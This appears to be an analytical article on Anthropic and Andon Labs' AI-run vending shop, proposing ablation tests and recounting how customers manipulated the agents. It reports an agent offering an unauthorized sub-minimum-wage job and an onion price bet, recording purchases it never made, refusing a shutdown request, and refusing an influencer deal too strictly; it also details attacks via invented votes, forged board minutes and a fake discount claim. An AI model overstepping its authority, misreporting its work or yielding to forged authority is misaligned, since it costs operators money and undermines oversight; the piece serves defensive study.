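Human approval was not really new in phase two. Andon Labs had played the wholesaler in phase one, so the agent already could not buy anything without going through people. Approval may have prevented large losses in both phases, but it is unlikely to explain the improvement between them.

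### A test that could separate the causes

Anthropic and Andon Labs could build a better test from their logs of customer requests. They could put the same requests to the full phase-two shop and to versions that each lack one change, then compare how many dollars each version gave away. If the full shop gave away $300 and the version without a CEO gave away $250, the CEO would have cost the shop $50 on those requests.

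Researchers have already built most of the parts. In *EAIR*, Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026) simulated a company where five AI service agents deal with the same customer in turn. Each agent can pay compensation up to its own limit, but the total must stay below a shared cap, so the agents can break the cap together without any of them exceeding its own limit. A ledger records every payment, so the researchers need not rely on the agents' own reports. When something goes wrong, a repair agent changes the controls in the simulation but not the models or the task, and the researchers rerun the case.

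The companies could model the requests on those in *Language Model Agents Under Attack* (Zhang, 2025). Zhang wrote 100 scripts in which customers seek refunds and other benefits they are not entitled to, and tested five models on them. The most consistently effective technique was to split a request into parts that each looked innocent and then get the model to combine them.

Zhang scored only the first reply, which would not be enough for Claudius because it was weakest in long conversations. A replay therefore needs customers who can keep talking. A recorded conversation cannot supply them, because once Claudius answers differently from the original, the customer's next message may make no sense.

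Fan and colleagues dealt with a similar problem in their simulated suppliers. Fixed rules set what price a supplier will accept and when it will compromise, and a language model only writes the reply. Simulated customers could also follow fixed rules. For example, a customer could first falsely claim that the shop promised something, then appeal to fairness, and give up after the twelfth refusal. Every version of the shop would then face an equally persistent customer, which would remove the effect of fatigue.

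A reasonable test would go roughly like this:

1. Collect a mix of requests from the logs, including ordinary orders, justified complaints and attempts to get something for nothing.
2. Have people decide in advance what the shop owes each customer, without knowing which version will handle the request.
3. Run every request through the full shop and through each version that lacks one change, many times over.
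4. Record discounts, free items, refunds and credits in dollars, and subtract whatever the shop owed.
5. Record separately any justified refunds that the shop refused and any honest sales that it lost.

The last step prevents a version from ranking best by refusing everybody. Ma and colleagues likewise record separately whether the agents broke a rule and whether they still completed the customer's legitimate task.

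Repeated runs matter because the same model can do much better in one run than in the next. On Andon Labs' leaderboard for Vending-Bench 2, the five-run averages for Claude Opus 5 and Opus 4.7 differ by only about $245, while the margins given for those averages are $2,094 and $1,181. The real shop has run only once, so chance may explain much of a good or bad month.

Removing one change at a time can mislead when two changes have the same effect. Suppose that either the newer model or the stricter prompt would be enough to make Claudius refuse a certain discount. Claudius would still refuse it if only one of them were removed, so both would appear useless. To catch this, the companies could also start from the phase-one shop and add one change at a time. Testing every combination would be more thorough, but seven changes already make 128 versions.

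Some runs would need to last for simulated weeks, because Seymour, the CEO, became more lenient over time. A test that restarted both agents before each request would probably make Seymour look better than it was.

A simple program would also be a useful comparison. Shi and colleagues found that four of the five AI agents they tested did worse than a program that managed stock by fixed rules. In Anthropic's shop, the equivalent might be a checkout with fixed prices and no discounts. It would give away almost nothing but could not take special orders, and comparing its profit with Claudius's would show how much Claudius's flexibility was worth.

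Simulated customers would still be less inventive than Anthropic's employees, so a trial in the real shop would be a valuable check. *Selling in the Wild* (2026) reports a randomized trial of a sales agent with real customers. The return rate was 4.0% with the agent and 4.1% without it. The agent made no unauthorized offers, and a rival agent made three. Andon Labs could similarly assign new orders at random to Claudius with or without a CEO.

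This is difficult because Anthropic's employees talk to one another. If one of them gets a discount from the version without a CEO, a colleague can ask the other version to match it out of fairness, and the two groups are no longer separate. Switching the CEO on and off for whole offices, a few weeks at a time, would reduce this problem, but with machines in only three cities it would take many months to collect enough comparisons.

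## Tricks that still worked after the changes

By late 2025 Anthropic's employees were pressing Claudius for deals less often, largely because they had moved on to other tricks. Few of these involved asking for a lower price. A customer might propose an unusual contract, report a large number of votes or produce an official-looking document. Some customers got what they wanted, but in other cases a colleague stepped in first.

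Anthropic chose these cases because they made good stories, and it does not say how many tricks Claudius turned away. The cases show which weaknesses remained in phase two, but not how often customers exploited them.

### The onion contract

In the onion deal, a product engineer asked whether Claudius would agree to a contract for a large amount of onions in January at a price fixed immediately. The engineer made no false claim, so there was nothing to disprove with the CRM. Claudius and Seymour had to judge whether a snack shop should make such a deal, and both were ready to go ahead.

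Seymour first looked for suppliers, then drafted terms under which the engineer would buy 400 pounds of onions in January directly from a supplier instead of from the shop. The shop and the engineer would then compare the market price with $0.65 a pound, and one would pay the other the difference. The shop would owe the engineer $140 if the price were $1.00 a pound and receive $60 if it were $0.50.

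The shop would therefore have been betting on the price of onions without charging a fee for the risk. Anyone who knew more about the onion market than the shop's two AI agents could have taken the better side of the bet. Human approval of purchases might not have caught the problem either, because the shop would not have bought anything.

Another employee told the agents that the plan would break the Onion Futures Act of 1958. Seymour cancelled the plan and apologized for "the initial overreach".

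The act probably did not cover this contract, although Anthropic says it very specifically bans contracts of this kind. The U.S. Code's *prohibition against dealings in motion picture box office receipts or onion futures* (2024) bans onion contracts made "on or subject to the rules of any board of trade", which broadly means an organized exchange. An agreement between an office shop and an employee over Slack is not a trade on an exchange, though other rules on financial contracts might have covered it.

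In the exchange Anthropic published, Seymour accepted the legal objection as readily as it had accepted the contract, and showed no sign of having looked up the law. Its readiness to agree protected the shop this time, but a customer could exploit it by inventing a law to get something for free.

### The security job

An employee on Anthropic's Education team reported seeing several people take items from the fridge without paying. The report may have been true, and Claudius could have compared its stock records with its sales to see whether anything was missing. Instead, it asked which items the thieves had taken so that it could message them and demand payment, although nobody knew who they were.

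Claudius then asked the employee to become its security officer for $10 an hour. In Anthropic's account, the employee had not asked for a job, so this was a mistake by the agent more than a trick by a customer.

Neither Seymour's approval rule nor the instruction to research costs prevented the wage offer. Claudius negotiated without consulting Seymour, and an agent could research every product as instructed without looking up the minimum wage.

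Another employee pointed out that Claudius had no authority to hire anyone and that $10 an hour was well below California's minimum wage. Claudius backed off, saying the job would need the CEO's approval anyway. The CEO, Seymour, had welcomed the onion contract, so it might have approved the job too.

Claudius had no payment interface, so it could not have paid the wages without a person's help. The more immediate danger was that the employee might have accepted the offer and started work, and the shop might then have owed them money.

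### Invented votes and a human CEO

Customers had more success in the vote to name the new CEO agent. The vote took place while Anthropic and Andon Labs were installing Seymour, so it shows how Claudius behaved partway through the changes, before it had a working supervisor.

In Anthropic's account, an employee called Mihir suggested naming the CEO "Big Dawg". A second employee told Claudius, without evidence, that their entire part of the organization had voted for the name, and Claudius believed them. The second employee then proposed changing it to "Big Mihir". Claudius apparently confused naming the CEO with choosing one, and announced that Mihir had been elected as the actual CEO.

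Petersson told Latent Space a somewhat different story. One man wanted to name the agent Jimmy Apples. He convinced Claudius that he was talking to Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive, and that Cook had agreed every Apple employee had voted for the name. Claudius added 164,000 votes and called this revolutionary for democracy. Later, another man persuaded Claudius that the vote was to choose the CEO, got his friends to vote for him and won.

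The two accounts also differ on how the human CEO left office. Anthropic says the project's overseers had to take control back from him and give it to Seymour, whereas Petersson says he resigned the next day. Both could be true if he resigned because the overseers wanted him out. There may also have been more than one false block vote, as Petersson remembers hundreds of messages in the thread. Anthropic's written account is probably more reliable on the sequence of events, because Petersson was speaking from memory on a podcast in June 2026 and could not remember how the agent finally came to be called Seymour Cash.

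Neither account mentions any software for counting the votes. Claudius seems to have kept the tally from what people told it on Slack, and to have counted claims about other people's votes as if they were actual votes. A poll that accepted one vote per Slack account would have prevented this. Even without one, Claudius should have been suspicious of a total of 164,000 in an office vote.

One of the podcast's hosts compared the Apple votes to privilege escalation, the computer security term for gaining more access than one is entitled to. The comparison fits the next step even better, because employees started with the right to suggest a name and one of them ended up in the position that was supposed to approve the shop's finances. Neither account mentions him using it to get free goods, but Claudius might well have accepted a discount that he approved.

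Andon Labs saw similar confusion in one of its 2025 deployments, where an agent created its own board of directors and, apparently on its own initiative, appointed a trusted customer as chairman.

### Sign-offs and gold bars

Employees also convinced Claudius to end all its messages with a particular emoji or sign-off. Anthropic does not report how long this lasted or who stopped it. None of the safeguards Anthropic describes would have applied, because the request cost nothing and broke no pricing rules.

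The joke was harmless, but it let a customer influence the agent's conversations with everyone else. That power normally belongs to the operator, who writes the system prompt. During the "happy hour", the agent seemed to care more about the scores a customer had asked for in every message than about its profits. A customer who can add a sign-off to every message might also try adding a promise of 10% off.

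Anthropic reports that employees tried to buy gold bars from the shop below market price so they could resell them at a profit, a form of arbitrage. It does not report that anyone succeeded. If the shop paid $4,000 for a bar and sold it for $3,800, the customer could make close to $200, because gold is much easier to resell than a tungsten cube.

The new price checks were better suited to stopping this trick than the others. The price of gold is public, so Claudius could have looked it up, and a person would still have had to approve the purchase. Seymour's 50% margin rule would have required Claudius to charge $8,000 for a $4,000 bar, which no sensible customer would pay. These checks may be why Anthropic describes no successful purchase, but it does not explain how the attempts ended.

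Accurate research would not have removed the risk entirely, because the price of gold keeps changing. If Claudius quoted $4,100 and left the offer open for a week, a customer could wait, then buy if the market price had risen to $4,300 or decline if it had fallen. To prevent this, the shop would have to make its quotes expire quickly or collect the money at once.

### The newsroom trial

As its own employees tested Claudius less, Anthropic let reporters at The Wall Street Journal try the set-ups from both phases. Katherine Long, an investigations reporter, spent more than 140 messages persuading the first version, which ran on Sonnet 3.7, that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, until it announced a two-hour giveaway. Rob Barry, the director of data journalism, then cited a fake company rule to tell it to stop charging, and it cut every price to zero.

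The second version, on Sonnet 4.5 with Seymour as CEO, ended the giveaway and held firm on prices for a while. Long then returned with forged documents. One was a PDF that supposedly proved the shop was a public-benefit corporation, which pursues a stated public purpose as well as profit. The PDF listed "fun, joy and excitement" among the newspaper's employees as part of the shop's mission. Long also wrote minutes of an invented board meeting, naming people in the Slack channel as board members. In them, the board suspended Seymour's power to approve decisions and temporarily halted all for-profit vending.

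The agents reacted well at first. Claudius warned Seymour that the minutes appeared to be fabricated and called them an attempt to usurp its authority. Seymour replied that it would remain in charge until someone proved otherwise. It told Claudius to demand that Long get one of four named people to confirm the meeting and, if she could not, to say publicly that the minutes were fabricated.

Seymour discussed the matter further with Claudius and eventually accepted the board's decision, and everything in the machine became free again. The newspaper does not describe anyone reversing this, though Andon Labs shut Claudius down at the end of the trial.

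### How the agents were talked round

The agents recognized the forgery, so better detection would not have been enough. They needed a reliable way to check the minutes and a reason to keep refusing until they had checked them.

Seymour's proposed check was weak because it relied on four people in the newsroom. They included Joanna, presumably Joanna Stern, who was hosting the experiment, and Rob, probably the Rob Barry who had invented the company rule. Any of them could have confirmed the meeting with one message, and all of them could take free snacks if it went through. Stern does not report whether anyone did confirm it.

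Seymour also demanded confirmation from an "actual board member", which shows that it accepted the board as real and doubted only the meeting. Andon Labs, which had set up the shop, could have told the agents that no such board existed. It could also have instructed them to refer any change in the CEO's powers to Andon Labs, which would have kept customers from deciding the matter.

Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that the context window had filled up. This could explain why the agents resisted at first and gave in later, since the reporters had been giving them a lot of new material.

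But a full context window does not completely explain what happened. When the minutes arrived, Claudius still noticed that they looked fabricated, and Seymour still said that its authority stood. Their later discussion changed the outcome, but The Wall Street Journal printed only the beginning of that discussion. Andon Labs could test the explanation by giving the same documents to fresh copies of both agents. If those copies also gave in, a full context window could not be the main cause.

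Logan Graham offered another explanation. He told the newspaper that the model behind Claudius had fewer guardrails than the versions of Claude available to the public, but he did not specify which ones were missing. Guardrails against dangerous content would probably have made little difference, because requests for free snacks are not dangerous. A filter for attempts to override an agent's instructions might have flagged the forged minutes. But Claudius had already flagged them itself, so the filter would have helped only if it could block the documents or alert a person.

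The two agents' tendency to end up agreeing with each other probably contributed too. In Anthropic's offices, Claudius had softened Seymour by pleading for individual customers. In the newsroom, though, Claudius began as the more suspicious of the two and reported a fraud. Both agents initially agreed on the right answer, then talked themselves into the wrong one, so a lenient agent wearing down a strict one doesn't fully explain the failure.

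### Why the two newsroom versions are hard to compare

It is tempting to treat the newsroom trial as a comparison between phase one and phase two with the same customers. But several things changed at once:

- The second version had a newer model as well as a CEO.
- It could also place small orders without a person's approval.
- The reporters had a week of practice before the second version arrived.
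- Long used a different trick each time, first giving Claudius a false identity and later forging documents about who controlled the shop.

The first version had also begun strictly. It refused to order a PlayStation 5 under any conditions when only a handful of people were in the channel, but weakened after nearly 70 journalists joined. So the second version's early refusals are not good evidence that it was more robust. It would help to know how many messages Long needed the second time, but the newspaper gives a count only for the Soviet story.

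The published losses don't resolve this either, because nobody has published a separate figure for the second version. The shop was already more than $1,000 in the red under the first. *Incident 1313* in the AI Incident Database, a public record of reported harms from AI, combines both versions in a single entry and dates the incident 18 December 2025. The article came out that day, but the machine had arrived in mid-November.

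Graham told the newspaper that earlier models would have done far worse and that even this chaos was enormous progress. He had seen more of the experiment than the reporters had. But both versions ended up giving everything away, and the newer one did so despite having a supervisor whose job was to prevent it.

### Claims that price research could not check

Most of these cases depended on a claim about who was in charge, what a rule required or what had happened. Price research could not show whether such claims were true, but the table gives a check that might have done so.

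| Claim | A check that might have settled it | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|
| A whole group voted for one name | A poll with one vote per Slack account | Counted the votes |
| The vote was to choose the CEO | The operators' instructions for the vote | Declared a human CEO |
| People were stealing from the fridge | Stock records compared with sales | Offered the person reporting it a job |
| US law banned the onion contract | The text of the law | Dropped the contract |
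| A board had suspended the CEO | Confirmation from Andon Labs | Doubted the minutes, then accepted them |

The $5 MacBook sale follows the same pattern. It relied on a copied Slack profile, and knowing the price of a laptop does not help an agent work out whether it is talking to its operator.

A false claim about authority can also make the price checks irrelevant. Even if Claudius knew exactly what each snack cost, it had no reason to charge more than that, or to charge at all, once the forged minutes convinced it that the board had halted all for-profit vending. Long did not have to argue about individual prices because the change applied to everything in the machine, whereas a customer who talks Claudius into a discount code usually saves money on one order.

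Software could limit the damage even when an agent believes a false claim. If the checkout rejected any price below cost unless Andon Labs approved it, the forged minutes would not have made the snacks free. This check would not have helped with the invented votes or the security job.

An agent also cannot ignore every claim it cannot verify. The employee who objected to the security job was right, despite having no proven authority over Claudius. A sensible compromise would be to let anyone persuade the agent to pause a deal, but to require the operator's confirmation before it relaxes a rule, changes who is in charge or gives something away. An employee could then still have stopped the onion contract with a dubious legal argument, but Long could not have removed Seymour with forged minutes. Customers could abuse this arrangement by blocking good sales, though that would usually cost the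 shop less than giving away its stock.

### A claimed discount at the Stockholm café

In mid-2026 a much simpler trick worked on an Andon Labs agent running a café in Stockholm. In a talk at the AI Engineer World's Fair, a conference for software developers, Petersson showed an email from a customer who said they had been given a 99% discount and asked how to apply it. The agent, which ran on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, didn't ask who had granted the discount and told the customer to mention it to the barista, who could adjust the price by hand.

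Petersson did not say whether the customer claimed the discount, and a skeptical barista could have refused it. He said such behavior was partly why Andon Labs replaced Gemini with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which proved much harder to manipulate.

The new agent was sometimes too strict. When an influencer offered to advertise the café to 17,000 followers in return for something free, the agent refused outright. Petersson thought the offer looked like a worthwhile investment, though nobody knows whether it would have brought in customers.

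The café agents ran on other companies' models, so their behavior is only indirect evidence about Claudius. It does show that in 2026 a customer could still get an agent to accept a discount just by claiming to have one already.

### The forged letter that failed

Vendo, the agent that bought supplies for *Fortune*'s conference in June 2026, did better against a forged document. Lichtenberg reports that an editor used Claude to write a fake letter on hotel letterhead, which named senior *Fortune* staff and instructed Vendo to treat a request as officially approved. Vendo rejected the letter. It also refused requests for edible insects, firearms and marijuana, which is legal in Arizona, where the conference took place.

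This looks like an improvement on the newsroom trial, where forged documents had worked about six months earlier. Fortune's *We Let AI Run a Vending Machine for our Trip to Arizona* (2026) describes Andon Labs' technology as powered by Claude, so Vendo may have run on a related model. But the page gives no version, and Andon Labs was using other companies' models in some of its businesses by then.

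What the letter was meant to authorize matters more. Lichtenberg does not specify this, but Petersson replied that he was relieved it was not so easy to get illegal goods from AIs. If the letter was for something illegal, Vendo had a reason to refuse even if it believed the letter was genuine. Claudius had refused to sell methamphetamine in phase one, even while it was handing out discount codes to almost anyone who asked. A forged letter asking for something ordinary, such as free snacks for the whole staff, would have been a better test.

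Vendo also had a different job. It bought essential items for people attending a conference, and Lichtenberg does not describe it setting prices or haggling with customers. About 25 editors and reporters took part in the test, compared with nearly 70 journalists in the newsroom, and they had a single event to prepare for. Long had needed hours of conversation to persuade the first version of Claudius, and Lichtenberg does not mention anyone at *Fortune* pressing Vendo for that long after it had turned them down.

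In a case closer to the newsroom coup, Vendo refused a *Fortune* employee's request to terminate itself and hand control to a human. Refusing was reasonable if the employee had no authority over Vendo, because any customer could shut down an agent that agreed to such requests. But an operator would want Vendo to obey the same request from Andon Labs. A single refusal does not show whether Vendo could tell an authorized request from an unauthorized one or would have resisted anyone who tried to switch it off.

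Vendo was less reliable with honest requests. It lost track of some and recorded purchases it had not made. Petersson said such an agent is really good at a single task but gets overwhelmed when people ask for a hundred things at once. Bad records also make deception easier, because an agent that doesn't know what it has bought or promised will struggle to contradict a customer who lies about it.

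Petersson acknowledged in his conference talk that cases from real businesses are anecdotes, and that Andon Labs cannot repeat them to measure how often something happens. To address this, the company has begun copying a real business at a chosen moment and continuing it in simulation. The agent keeps its real history up to that point, so it is unlikely to notice the switch at first.

Andon Labs tried this with a request that one of its AI radio stations had received for a Nazi marching song. It replayed the request 25 times with each of four models. Grok 4.3 played the song in more than 90% of the trials and Gemini 3.5 Flash in about half, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 refused every time. Researchers could use the same method to rerun Claudius from the moment Long posted her forged minutes, with and without Seymour. Because the agents in the newsroom held out at first, each trial would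 have to continue well beyond the first refusal.
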